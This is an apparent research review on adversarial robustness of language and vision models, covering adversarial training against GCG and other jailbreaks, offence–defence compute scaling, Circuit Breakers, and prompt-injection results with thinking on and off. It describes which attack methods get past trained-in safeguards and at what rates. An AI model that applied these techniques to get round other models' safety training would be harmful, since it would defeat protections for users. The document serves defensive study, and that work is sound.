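### Training against one attack, step by step

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough experiment of this kind in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, covering models from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. They used two open model families: Pythia, which comes in many sizes trained on the same data, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They turned the models into classifiers, which choose between two labels instead of writing text. The six tasks included spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding which of two words is longer. An attack counted as successful if the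 classifier was right before it and wrong after it.

All the attacks added a short string of mostly meaningless text. The strongest, GCG, uses the model's internals to improve ten tokens step by step. BEAST builds a 25-token string without access to the internals. A third attack repeatedly tries random tokens.

The adversarial training loop ran as follows:

1. Attack 200 training examples, using the current version of the model, and add the results to a pool.
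2. Assemble 1,000 examples for the round. In the first round, 200 of them are attacked and 800 are ordinary. From the fourth round on, 800 are attacked, with a preference for recent ones and ones the model handles badly.
3. Train the model on these examples and save a copy.
4. Repeat with a stronger attack. GCG starts at 8 steps and reaches 64 by the last round.

The increase in strength matters because the improving model soon learns to resist a fixed attack and then learns little more from it. The experimenters gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest 5, so that every size used a similar amount of compute.

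On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, when the pool held only 1,000 attacked examples. With further rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, whereas other researchers have reported that this kind of protection lowers it.

### Stronger, different and moved attacks

| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
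|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Protection carried over at every size |
| GCG | BEAST, a weaker method | Protection carried over at every size |
| Random tokens | GCG | Small models improved from above 95% attack success to below 75%; larger models gained less |
| GCG at the end of the input | GCG 90% of the way through | Larger models kept most of their protection; smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
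| GCG at the end of the input | GCG at the start | No size was reliably protected |

Protection spread more easily from a strong attack to a weak one than the other way round. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the published data for four of the tasks, following a preregistered plan. GCG's success rate did not fall to 10% against any saved model of any size trained on random tokens, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Howe and colleagues suspect that training on random strings teaches a small model to guard against odd text at the end of an input, which helps if it had almost no defence to begin with, but that larger models need training on more sophisticated attacks.

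The failure against strings at the start of the input is the most informative result, because the attack used the same method and access to the model as in training and changed only the string's position. In training, the malicious string always came at the end, so a model could do well by learning to discount the last few words. That shortcut would help a little against a string near the end but not against one at the front. The experimenters didn't test this explanation, and they ran the front-position test only once per model because it was expensive.

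How large a model had to be to keep its protection at the nearby position also depended on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, kept its protection when detecting spam but not when judging which of two conversations was more harmless.

Greater general ability therefore seems to help trained-in protection spread, at least over short distances.

### Size without safety training

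Howe and colleagues also attacked the classifiers before any adversarial training, to measure the effect of model size alone. Size seemed to help a great deal on film reviews, where GCG succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the 12-billion-parameter one less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on the word-length task. Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed, with some benefit from size on film reviews and harmlessness and none on spam.

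The word-length prompt told the model to ignore everything after the second word, which is where the attack was placed. That rule is as clear as the one in the arithmetic tests on o1, where longer thinking pushed attack success towards zero. But a classifier answers in a single step, so it can't go back and check the rule. It had also learned the task from clean examples, where ignoring the instruction didn't hurt its accuracy. A clear rule may not help much if the model has no time to apply it and hasn't practised doing so.

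Robustness also varies irregularly with size in other kinds of model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three sizes of reward model, which score other models' answers during training. The middle-sized one, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the most robust, but attacks that inserted extra sentences worked better on larger models. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) covers search models that match questions to documents. Their robustness followed no regular curve with size before adversarial training, but fit one well afterward.

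*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports results more favourable to larger models. It compares 21 pretrained models that had to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt while an attacker tampered with the prompt. Higher-capacity models generally tolerated more tampering, although one 3-billion-parameter model slightly outdid a 7-billion-parameter one. Models with less than 70% accuracy on clean prompts had almost no tolerance, so some of the trend may reflect competence at the task. Howe and colleagues largely removed this effect from their own results by counting only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

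### Fewer examples, more compute

In adversarial training, larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, so they needed fewer examples. They still used more compute, because every example cost more. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly

$$C\approx 6ND$$

arithmetic operations. Searching for attacks gets more expensive too, since GCG has to run the model at every step.

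Canale measured both effects for Pythia on the spam task, with a target GCG success rate of at most 10%. As model size $N$ increased, the number of examples needed fell as $N^{-0.42}$ and the compute needed grew as $N^{0.60}$. By these estimates, a model 100 times larger needs about a seventh as many examples, but each takes about 100 times as much compute, so the total compute is about 15 times as large. Pretraining compute grows faster, so adversarial training fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

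The evidence that larger models learn robustness faster is weaker. Howe and colleagues found that models of all sizes improved at similar rates, so part of the larger models' advantage was that they started out more robust. The schedule also favoured larger models, because a model with 5 rounds faced strong attacks almost immediately, while one with 60 rounds spent a long time on weak ones. Canale points out that this probably inflated the compute the small models needed and made compute appear to grow more slowly with model size than it does. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same schedule, the estimated exponent was 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to be conclusive.

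### The offence–defence slope

A defender can always buy more adversarial training, and an attacker can always run the attack for longer. To compare the two, Howe and colleagues asked how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate on a single input, after the defender has spent a given amount on training. On logarithmic axes the points lie roughly on a line, which corresponds to

$$A=c\,D^{s}.$$

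$A$ is the attacker's compute, $D$ now stands for the defender's compute, $c$ is a constant, and $s$ is the slope of the line. If $s=1$, doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute needed for an attack. In the main experiments, the slope was below 1 for every model size.

If the slope were 0.8, for example, doubling the defender's compute would multiply the compute the attacker needs by $2^{0.8}\approx1.74$. If both sides doubled their compute ten times, each would have 1,024 times as much as before, but the attacker would need only 256 times as much to stay at 2%. The attacker would then have four times the compute required. To keep up each time the attacker's compute doubles, the defender would have to multiply its own by about 2.4.

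What the surplus buys depends on a second curve. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rises smoothly with compute. They describe it with a straight line between the logarithm of the odds of success and the logarithm of the attacker's compute, $\kappa$:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

Here $\rho$ is the success rate, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If $a$ were 0.5, an attacker would need four times the compute to double the odds of success, which would raise a 2% success rate to about 4%.

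The defence can still be worthwhile with a slope below 1, because the defender trains once while the attacker needs compute for each input. Training that used only 0.001% of the pretraining compute cut GCG's success rate on spam from 50% to under 10% at the same attack strength. But the slope was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training, and real attackers can choose which attack to use.

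### Why larger models might eventually favour the defender

Howe and colleagues nevertheless think that defenders could win in the long run. The line for each model size rises too slowly to favour the defender, but the lines for larger models sit higher, and they also start further to the left when compute is expressed as a share of pretraining compute. A defender who switches to a larger model and trains it adversarially therefore moves to a better line. If the lines keep shifting this way, an attack will eventually require more compute than the defence against it.

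This assumes that a pattern found below 12 billion parameters continues in much larger models. Canale's reanalysis weakly suggests that it might not, since the resources needed to reach the robustness target seemed to rise faster among the larger models. This result was just short of statistical significance ($p=0.06$).

It also assumes that attackers need more compute to attack a larger model. That is true of GCG, which runs the target model over a hundred times per step, but attacks that use less compute largely avoid this. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute needed to jailbreak half of a set of forbidden requests on Qwen2.5 chat models. GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the model with 7 billion parameters as against the one with 0.5 billion. An attack that fills in ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much, and within ten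 attempts it still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model.

An attacker can also optimise strings on a small model and use them against a larger one. Strings that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised on the 0.5-billion-parameter model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, which is newer and much larger. Further optimisation on the small model didn't raise that rate much, but this method took a fraction of the compute of a direct attack.

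The extrapolation also holds the attacker's method fixed, which leaves out more capable attackers and better attacks. Defences could improve too. Howe and colleagues note that finding training examples with GCG takes a lot of compute, and that methods that work on a model's internal state could change the slope in the defender's favour. Their projection that defence will win is best read as conditional on bigger models continuing to shift the lines and attackers continuing to use the same kind of attack.

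### From classifiers to assistants

Classifiers suited this experiment because each input has a correct label, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked. They also answer without writing out reasoning, which makes the results an unusually clean measure of trained-in robustness. The results are directly relevant to moderation filters, many of which are classifiers.

Unlike the models in the experiment, an assistant has to decide whether a request is acceptable, and people often disagree about that. It may also talk to an attacker over many turns, use tools, or reason before answering, and the experiment included none of these. The experiment's attacks were mostly gibberish in a known place, while many jailbreaks are fluent text. For these reasons, Canale says that the scaling result does not bear directly on assistants.

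Howe and colleagues ran one test on models that write answers. Under a GCG attack, Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests more reliably as they grew, improving steadily from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. But Alibaba had already given these models safety training, so the test can't separate the effect of size from the effect of that training. Outsiders also rarely know which attacks the developer of a commercial assistant used in training, so they usually can't tell whether a test attack is new to the model.

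### Training on more varied requests

Adversarially trained chat models sometimes resist an elaborately optimised attack but comply when someone translates the same request or puts it in the past tense. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trace this to the outer part of the training objective, which averages over a small, fixed set of requests. Even when the inner search works well, that set leaves out most phrasings.

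Hu and colleagues address this by generating the missing phrasings. They give harmful answers to a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, and have it generate requests that might lead to those answers. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generate 1,000 requests and keep the 16 that work best on the target model. They then train on these 1,600 requests, adding disturbances to the embeddings as earlier methods do. They report considerably better robustness than methods that use a fixed dataset.

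They also prove a guarantee. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in size and the generator's distribution of requests differs from the real one by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, then

$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{generated}}|\le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where each $R$ is the average worst-case loss over one of the distributions. With $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the two averages can differ by at most 0.2. In practice, no one can measure $\varepsilon$ directly, because no one has the real distribution. The guarantee also concerns requests as they occur in natural language, and an attacker doesn't draw requests from that distribution. An attacker looks for the rare ones that work.

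Safety training on adversarial requests written in ordinary language can even leave a model weaker against other kinds of attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B before and after such training. With ten attempts per request, the success rate of an attacker model that rewrites its prompts fell from 98% to 75%. The success rate of template attacks barely changed, from 86% to 83%, while that of GCG rose from 36% to 67%.

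Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the GCG result to a mismatch between the training data and the strange strings that GCG produces. That would explain why the training didn't help, but not why the attack became almost twice as successful. A developer who tested only with rewritten prompts would have missed the increase.

### Training internal representations

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes another method, which disturbs the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its answer). As with nudges to embeddings, the trainer doesn't need an example of the input that would cause a failure.

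Representation rerouting, or Circuit Breakers, works on activations too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as finding a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to jailbreaks, then training the model so that its activations no longer resemble that direction. If all jailbreaks produced the same internal pattern, this would stop them regardless of wording.

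Xu and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers against 13 jailbreak methods on two small models. The table gives the relative reduction in attack success for six of the methods.

| Type of attack | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scrambling of the text | 91% | 94% |
| Search guided by output probabilities | 90% | 90% |
| Rewriting by an attacker model | 76% | 47% |
| Splitting the request into parts | 97% | 23% |
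| Disguising the request as code | 29% | 80% |
| Steering over several turns | 24% | 63% |

The protection extends to several quite different attacks, which is better than training on one string at one position achieved. But large gaps remain, and they differ between models. Splitting up the request was almost useless against the protected Llama model but remained effective against Mistral. Disguising the request as code was almost useless against Mistral, but it still succeeded about 41% of the time on Llama, compared with 57.5% without the defence. A developer therefore can't assume that a method tested on one model will have the same weaknesses on another.

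An attacker trained to find new strategies does even better. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, such an attacker reached a 73% success rate against a model with representation rerouting, using only single-turn attacks. It also succeeded 57% of the time against a model with latent adversarial training, which it had not been trained against. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break other trained-in defences, including Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign. The last two train models to keep instructions separate from data.

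### When protection does spread

Trained-in protection can extend beyond a narrow range of attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects a few attention heads, the components that move information between words, and adjusts how strongly they act. Its developers trained it on different sets of harmful requests and compared the results.

| Harmful examples used in training | Attacks rejected, on average | Over-refusal rate |
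|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| GCG attacks only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

Training on plain requests, with no jailbreaks, worked almost as well as training on all three types. This suggests that the model could already detect harmful requests under most of these disguises, and that training taught it to act on what it detected rather than to recognise particular disguises. If so, the protection should extend to any attack that leaves this detection intact, but not to others. Average rejection rates can also hide a single attack that works well, as the results for Circuit Breakers show.

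In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue that most new jailbreaks recombine a limited set of older tricks. They collected these tricks into a dictionary and found that combinations of its entries could reconstruct attacks left out of it. They then trained models on many different combinations and report that this gave strong protection against unseen jailbreaks.

On this view, the variety of tricks in the training data matters more than the number of attacks. The view also suggests choosing test attacks by the tricks they use. An attack can be new to a model and still consist entirely of tricks from its training, so testers should check for this overlap before treating the result as evidence about new kinds of attack.

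## Telling the two sources apart in one model

The thinking-budget experiments and the classifier experiments each measure one kind of protection. A tester has to vary both kinds in the same model to find out whether they add together, overlap or depend on each other.

### The two-by-two test

The tester starts with two copies of one base model. One copy gets training against a class of attacks. The other gets an equal amount of ordinary training, so that any difference between them comes from the attacks in the data and not simply from more training. Both copies then face attacks at a low and a high thinking budget, which makes four conditions. Write $S_{00}$ for the attack success rate with neither source of protection, $S_{01}$ with extra reasoning only, $S_{10}$ with targeted training only, and $S_{11}$ with both. Three quantities summarise the result:

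$$R=\tfrac12\big[(S_{00}-S_{01})+(S_{10}-S_{11})\big]$$

$$T=\tfrac12\big[(S_{00}-S_{10})+(S_{01}-S_{11})\big]$$

$$I=(S_{10}-S_{11})-(S_{00}-S_{01})$$

The main effects $R$ and $T$ are the average reductions in attack success from extra reasoning and from training, respectively. The interaction $I$ measures how much more the extra reasoning helps the trained copy than the untrained one.

| Invented result | Neither | Reasoning only | Training only | Both | $R$ | $T$ | $I$ |
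|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sources add | 80% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Each strengthens the other | 80% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| They overlap | 80% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 25 | 45 | −30 |

In the middle row, reasoning alone lowers the attack success rate by 20 points and training alone lowers it by 30. If the effects were additive, 30% of attacks would still succeed against a model with both, but only 10% do. The additional 20-point reduction can't be attributed to either source alone.

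The main effects don't show this. Averaging gives half of the interaction to each, so they always sum to the total improvement, here 70 points. A developer could truthfully report average contributions of 30 points from reasoning and 40 from training. A reader might then infer that losing the training would remove 40 points of the improvement, when it would remove 50 with reasoning on.

Whether the two sources overlap can depend on whether their effects are measured in percentage points or ratios. In the last row, reasoning lowers attack success by 40 points in the untrained copy but only 10 in the trained one, so the overlap looks large in points. In ratios there is no interaction, because reasoning halves attack success in both copies. Percentage points are better for counting how many attacks get through, and ratios for working out how many attempts an attacker needs per success.

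Interactions also take a lot of data to detect. If each condition uses its own set of $n$ scenarios, the standard error of $I$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum S(1-S)}{n}},$$

where the sum runs over the four success rates. For the middle row with 100 scenarios per condition, that is 8.6 percentage points, so an interaction of 20 points is only a little more than two standard errors from zero. Detecting an interaction of 5 points equally well would take well over a thousand scenarios per condition. Running the same scenarios in all four conditions usually reduces the number needed.

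The attacker needs to start from scratch in each condition. If it has practised only on the untrained copy, it may fail against the trained copy because its attacks are out of date, which would make $T$ look larger than it is.

Outsiders can't run this test on a commercial model because they can't get a copy that hasn't had the targeted training. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models, or from experiments that cover only part of the table.

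### Vision models with low, medium and high adversarial training

*Get RICH or Die Scaling*, by Tavish McDonald and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, comes closest to the full design. Its experiments use models that read images. An attacker can manipulate these models by slightly changing the brightness of many pixels at once.

Three of the models are versions of LLaVA-v1.5. The original had no adversarial training. FARE uses an image encoder (the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model) retrained against changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. Delta2 had adversarial training against changes of up to 8 levels, both while its encoder learned to read images and while the whole model learned to follow instructions. Under attack, the original averaged 1.0 on four captioning and question-answering benchmarks, FARE averaged 20.1, and Delta2 averaged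 61.5.

In the first experiment, each model had to describe a photograph with the attacker's text written on it. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each pixel by up to 16 levels to make the model repeat that text. McDonald and colleagues ran the attack with and without a security specification, an instruction to describe only the parts of the image that weren't text. They measured robustness by the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the attacker's text.

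| Model | Step 100, no specification | Step 100, with specification | Step 300, no specification | Step 300, with specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (no adversarial training) | 6.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE (light) | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2 (heavy) | 13.5 | 21.2 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

By step 100, the specification had raised the weakest model's loss by 3.5 points and lowered the strongest model's by 7.7. The 11.2-point difference between these effects is larger than the 7.1-point gap between the two models without a specification. The specification apparently harmed the weakest model and helped the strongest, although each figure averages only two runs.

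However, the benefit depended on the experimenters starting the model's reply with a correct description of the photograph, which let the model satisfy both the user and the specification by stopping there. Without this opening, the specification had little effect on any of the three models. It also didn't help Delta2 when the opening consisted of random tokens. The result shows that a heavily trained model can use a rule together with an answer that already follows it, but the model did no reasoning of its own.

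The second experiment repeated the specification in the prompt as a crude substitute for reasoning. The model had to name an object's shape, colour or texture in one word while the attacker pushed it towards a wrong word. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed across 12 combinations of image and question.

| Model | Largest pixel change | Steps, no specification | Steps, specification repeated five times | Ratio |
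|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 16 levels | 5.7 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| FARE | 16 levels | 18.8 | 27.2 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA | 64 levels | 6.2 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| FARE | 64 levels | 6.7 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| Delta2 | 64 levels | 25.4 | 63.2 | 2.5 |

At 16 levels, no attack on Delta2 succeeded within 100 steps. At 64 levels, repeating the rule helped Delta2 far more than the other two, whether the gain is measured in extra steps or as a ratio.

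The table gives weak evidence for McDonald and colleagues' second conclusion, that a lightly trained model gains more from the specification when the attack is closer to what the model saw in training. FARE gained 8.4 steps against the smaller attack and 2.5 against the larger one, but in percentage terms the gains were nearly the same (45% and 37%), and the averages for the smaller attack have standard errors of about 7 steps.

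Successful attacks on Delta2 also looked different from those on LLaVA. The attacker made LLaVA call a ball a cube by adding what looked like noise, but to get the same answer from Delta2, it had to turn the ball into something box-shaped, which made the answer arguably correct.

The third experiment used real written reasoning. The model had to pick the right label out of 30 for each of 200 images from Attack-Bard, a collection of pictures that researchers had altered to fool other models. It answered either directly or after writing up to 500 tokens of reasoning.

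| Model | Accuracy on clean images, direct → with reasoning | Accuracy on attacked images, direct → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

On attacked images, the gains were 6.5, 9.5 and 11.0 points. McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the two adversarially trained models improved significantly at the 1% level. But a significant gain in one model and a non-significant gain in another don't show that the two gains differ significantly. Delta2's gain exceeds LLaVA's by 4.5 points, or nine images, and the standard error of that difference is about five points, by a rough calculation from the published p-values.

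Comparing the gains on clean and attacked images gives better evidence. Reasoning helped LLaVA 6 points less on attacked images than on clean ones. For Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, two much larger models also without adversarial training, the gain was about 5 points smaller. FARE and Delta2 gained at least as much on attacked images as on clean ones. A pattern across five models is more persuasive than any single gap, and the results from the two large models make it unlikely that size explains the pattern.

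The last experiment is nearly a two-by-two design, varying both adversarial training and reasoning length. McDonald and colleagues took InternVL 3.5 GPT-OSS 20B, an open model trained to reason at length, and gave its image encoder light adversarial training. They forced the original and the retrained copy to reason for fixed numbers of tokens about the Attack-Bard images, repeating each test 30 times. Longer reasoning substantially improved accuracy in the retrained copy but did little for the original. One image showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. In 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the retrained copy mentioned the snout 28 times, while the original mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent, and gave the wrong answer.

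Here the same base model appears with and without targeted training, and the reasoning is real, but there is no control copy with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. The strength of the interaction also depended on how the experimenters trained the model. Some copies, trained against smaller pixel changes, started out more accurate on attacked images and less accurate on clean ones, and they gained little from longer reasoning. Their training may already have prevented most of the mistakes that reasoning could have corrected, as in the overlap row of the invented table.

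### Why reasoning might need training first

McDonald and colleagues propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which is that extra reasoning protects a model more when the model's training data better reflect the components of the attacked input. To follow a rule about an image, the model first has to recognize what the image contains. If an attack makes it misread the image, more reasoning only draws further conclusions from that mistake. Adversarial training lets the model recognize the contents of attacked images again, so extra reasoning can then help it follow the rule.

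They illustrated this by separating perception from reasoning. Each LLaVA model described the attacked images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from early 2025, chose a label from the description alone, at low or high effort. One image showed an American coot, a black water bird. The original LLaVA described it as an abstract representation of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" at both effort levels. FARE described a black duck, and Claude chose "drake" at both levels. Delta2 described a black bird that might be a duck, and Claude chose the wrong bird at low effort and the coot at high effort.

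Across the whole image set, extra effort gave no benefit when the descriptions came from the original LLaVA. This test is somewhat biased towards the hypothesis because Claude never saw the images, so more thinking could not recover details that the descriptions left out. A model that reads the image itself may be able to look at it again.

The hypothesis does explain a result that clear rules alone can't. When Zaremba and colleagues tested the image-reading version of o1 on Attack-Bard, attacks succeeded 46% of the time with little thinking and 39% with the most. Naming the object in a picture is about as unambiguous as arithmetic, where more thinking pushed attack success towards zero. The hypothesis would explain this gap by saying that o1 could read the attacker's text but could not see the attacked pictures properly. Claude at low effort, working from a robust model's descriptions of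 the pictures, did better than o1 at maximum effort.

A result on text is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. In Zaremba and colleagues' tests, extra thinking usually helped even against optimised embeddings, which are unlike anything in ordinary training data. This may be because the rule and the question remained readable around the corrupted part. But without an independent measure of how closely an input resembles the training data, a defender of the hypothesis could explain away almost any result in this way.

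Most jailbreaks and prompt injections are in plain language, which models read easily. If the hypothesis is right, reasoning could help against these attacks without adversarial training, and should help least against strings of optimised gibberish.

### Pairs of reasoning and ordinary models

Another approach is to compare a reasoning model with a closely related model that answers directly. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three such pairs of open models, using 35 sets of ready-made attacks. On average, attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.53% against the others. The average difference is small because much larger differences in both directions partly cancel out.

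| Type of attack | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from an automated tree search | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Optimised string at the end of the request | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Malicious web scripts | 33.1% | 4.4% |

The reasoning models did worse on four of the seven types, and their lead in the overall average depends on the mix of attacks, so an average like this can't show whether reasoning helps. Role-play jailbreaks make up 17 of the 35 sets, while the tree search and the optimised string have one each. If all seven types count equally, the ranking reverses, with averages of 44.4% for the ordinary models and 45.1% for the reasoning models.

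The three model pairs disagree on optimised strings, although the result at first sight fits the RICH hypothesis, since reasoning should help least here. Attack success rose from 0% to 47.4% between DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and from 0% to 42.3% between the two Qwen models, but fell from 23.1% to 0% between the two Llama models. Tree-search attacks split the same way, with success rising from 3.7% to 81.5% for DeepSeek and falling from 48.1% to 25.9% for Llama. All the tree-search percentages are multiples of 1/27, so each is probably based on about 27 replies. Even with so few replies, DeepSeek's increase from one success to 22 is hard to attribute to chance.

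The disagreement probably comes largely from how the pairs differ. The ordinary Qwen model is specialised for writing code. Meta's ordinary Llama model has 70 billion parameters, while its reasoning counterpart, made by NVIDIA, has 49 billion. Each reasoning model also had further training that may have changed its refusals as well as its reasoning. In the notation of the two-by-two test, a pair like this may compare $S_{00}$ with $S_{11}$, or $S_{10}$ with $S_{01}$, and an outsider can't tell which. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may have learned to recognise obvious code injection as dangerous, which would make their best result partly trained-in.

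### Thinking on and off in Claude

Switching thinking on and off in a single model avoids those differences, because the weights stay the same. Anthropic published this comparison for several Claude models in its 2026 system cards. All the models had been through safety training, so the comparison covers only the trained half of the two-by-two table, $S_{10}$ against $S_{11}$.

Each cell below gives the percentage of individual prompt injection attempts that succeeded with thinking on, then with thinking off, both without the extra safeguards against injection. The figures come from the cards for Opus 4.6 (February), Opus 4.8 (May) and Fable 5.1 (September). The attacks and scenarios changed between cards, so only the two numbers within a cell can be compared.

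| Model | Coding, on / off | Computer use, on / off | Web browsing, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3 / 31.6 | 41.8 / 19.0 | 20.45 / 16.23 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 28.0 / 35.4 | 6.40 / 5.06 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 / 0 | 17.8 / 20.0 | 0.29 / 0.49 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03 / 17.44 | 7.14 / 6.21 | 31.5 / 17.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30 / 0.15 | 2.25 / 4.86 | – |
| Opus 5 | – | 0.18 / 3.57 | – |

In coding, thinking mostly helped. Sonnet 5 was the exception, but attacks on it succeeded so rarely that the gap was about 24 successes against 12 in 8,000 attempts, and the gap reversed under Gray Swan's stronger attacker. In web browsing, injections succeeded more often with thinking on in five of seven models, counting the May card's results for Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

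In Opus 4.8, thinking cut the success rate of coding attacks by more than half but raised that of browsing attacks from 17.8% to 31.5%. Attackers broke 81 of the 129 browsing environments with thinking on and 60 with it off, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance. Anthropic notes that professional testers developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, so the attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. It doesn't explain the effect of thinking.

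The answer can also depend on the measure. In computer use, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded slightly more often with thinking on than with it off, but they succeeded in fewer scenarios (7 of 14, compared with 9).

Thinking appeared to weaken Opus 4.6 on a separate benchmark in the February card. Attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time with thinking on and 14.8% with it off. The benchmark has only 19 scenarios, each worth 5.3 percentage points, so the gap equals a little over one scenario. Anthropic couldn't examine the failures because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private.

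Anthropic also said the result differed from earlier Claude models, which thinking had made more robust. The tables in the same card don't generally support this. With thinking, more browsing attacks succeeded against both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and more than twice as many computer-use attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6, however, did slightly better with thinking in both settings.

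The figures for newer models needed a correction. Computer-use attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.57% of attempts with thinking off and 0.18% with it on. Anthropic's July 2026 card for the model had reported 0.39% without thinking and 0.54% with it, which suggested that thinking made no difference. In September, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had found an error in the set-up. The runs labelled "without thinking" had used adaptive thinking, in which the model adjusts how much it reasons.

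The apparent twentyfold benefit comes from only a few scenarios. The 3.57% is 100 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in 4 of the 14 scenarios, and the 0.18% is 5 successes in a single scenario. The table omits Opus 5's coding result because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 57% of the requests. Sonnet 5 used no fallback in coding.

Even in a clean comparison, turning thinking off may remove more than reasoning. If a developer ran most of its training against injections with thinking on, the model may have learned to resist them in its reasoning, so turning thinking off would also remove some of the trained-in protection. If most of that training took place with thinking off, the trained-in protection could instead be weaker with thinking on. The cards don't report how the training was divided between the two modes.

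Outside testers are losing the ability to make this comparison. Fable 5.1 doesn't let customers turn thinking off, and Opus 5.5 returns an error if a request tries to, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Migration* (2026). On these models, testers can compare only effort levels.

### Search and adversarial training in Go programs

Researchers could separate the two sources more cleanly in Go programs several years earlier. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, combines a neural network that judges positions with a search that looks ahead before each move. The number of positions the search examines per move, called visits, works much like a thinking budget. Anyone can change this number without changing the network, and KataGo's developers can retrain the network without changing the search.

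Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained an attacking program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. The attacking program steered the game towards circular groups of stones, which KataGo misjudged, but it wasn't a strong player in general.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from hand-written positions of this kind, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attack gradually stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the improved networks, using the equivalent of about 1,155 days on a single graphics chip, and it began winning again. It won 47% of 400 games against a KataGo network using 4,096 visits per move, and 17.5% of 40 games when the same network used 100,000.

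About 24 times as much search cut the attacker's win rate against the adversarially trained network by well over half. The lower rate represents only seven wins, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Search clearly protected the network, though it didn't make it safe. Both win rates come from the adversarially trained network, so they can't show whether search would have helped one without adversarial training as much against the same attacker.

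Go's rules define exactly which moves are legal and what counts as winning, so an unclear specification can't explain KataGo's losses. But KataGo's search relies on its network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges circular groups, searching further ahead helps only when the search gets far enough to reach their capture. The same difficulty appears in the RICH hypothesis, where reasoning can't do much with an image that the model has misread.

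The Go results also show why an experiment needs a fresh attacker in each condition. Adversarial training looked like a complete defence against the original attacker, but it was only a partial defence against the retrained one, making attacks require more compute. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could eventually make an attack require more compute than anyone has.

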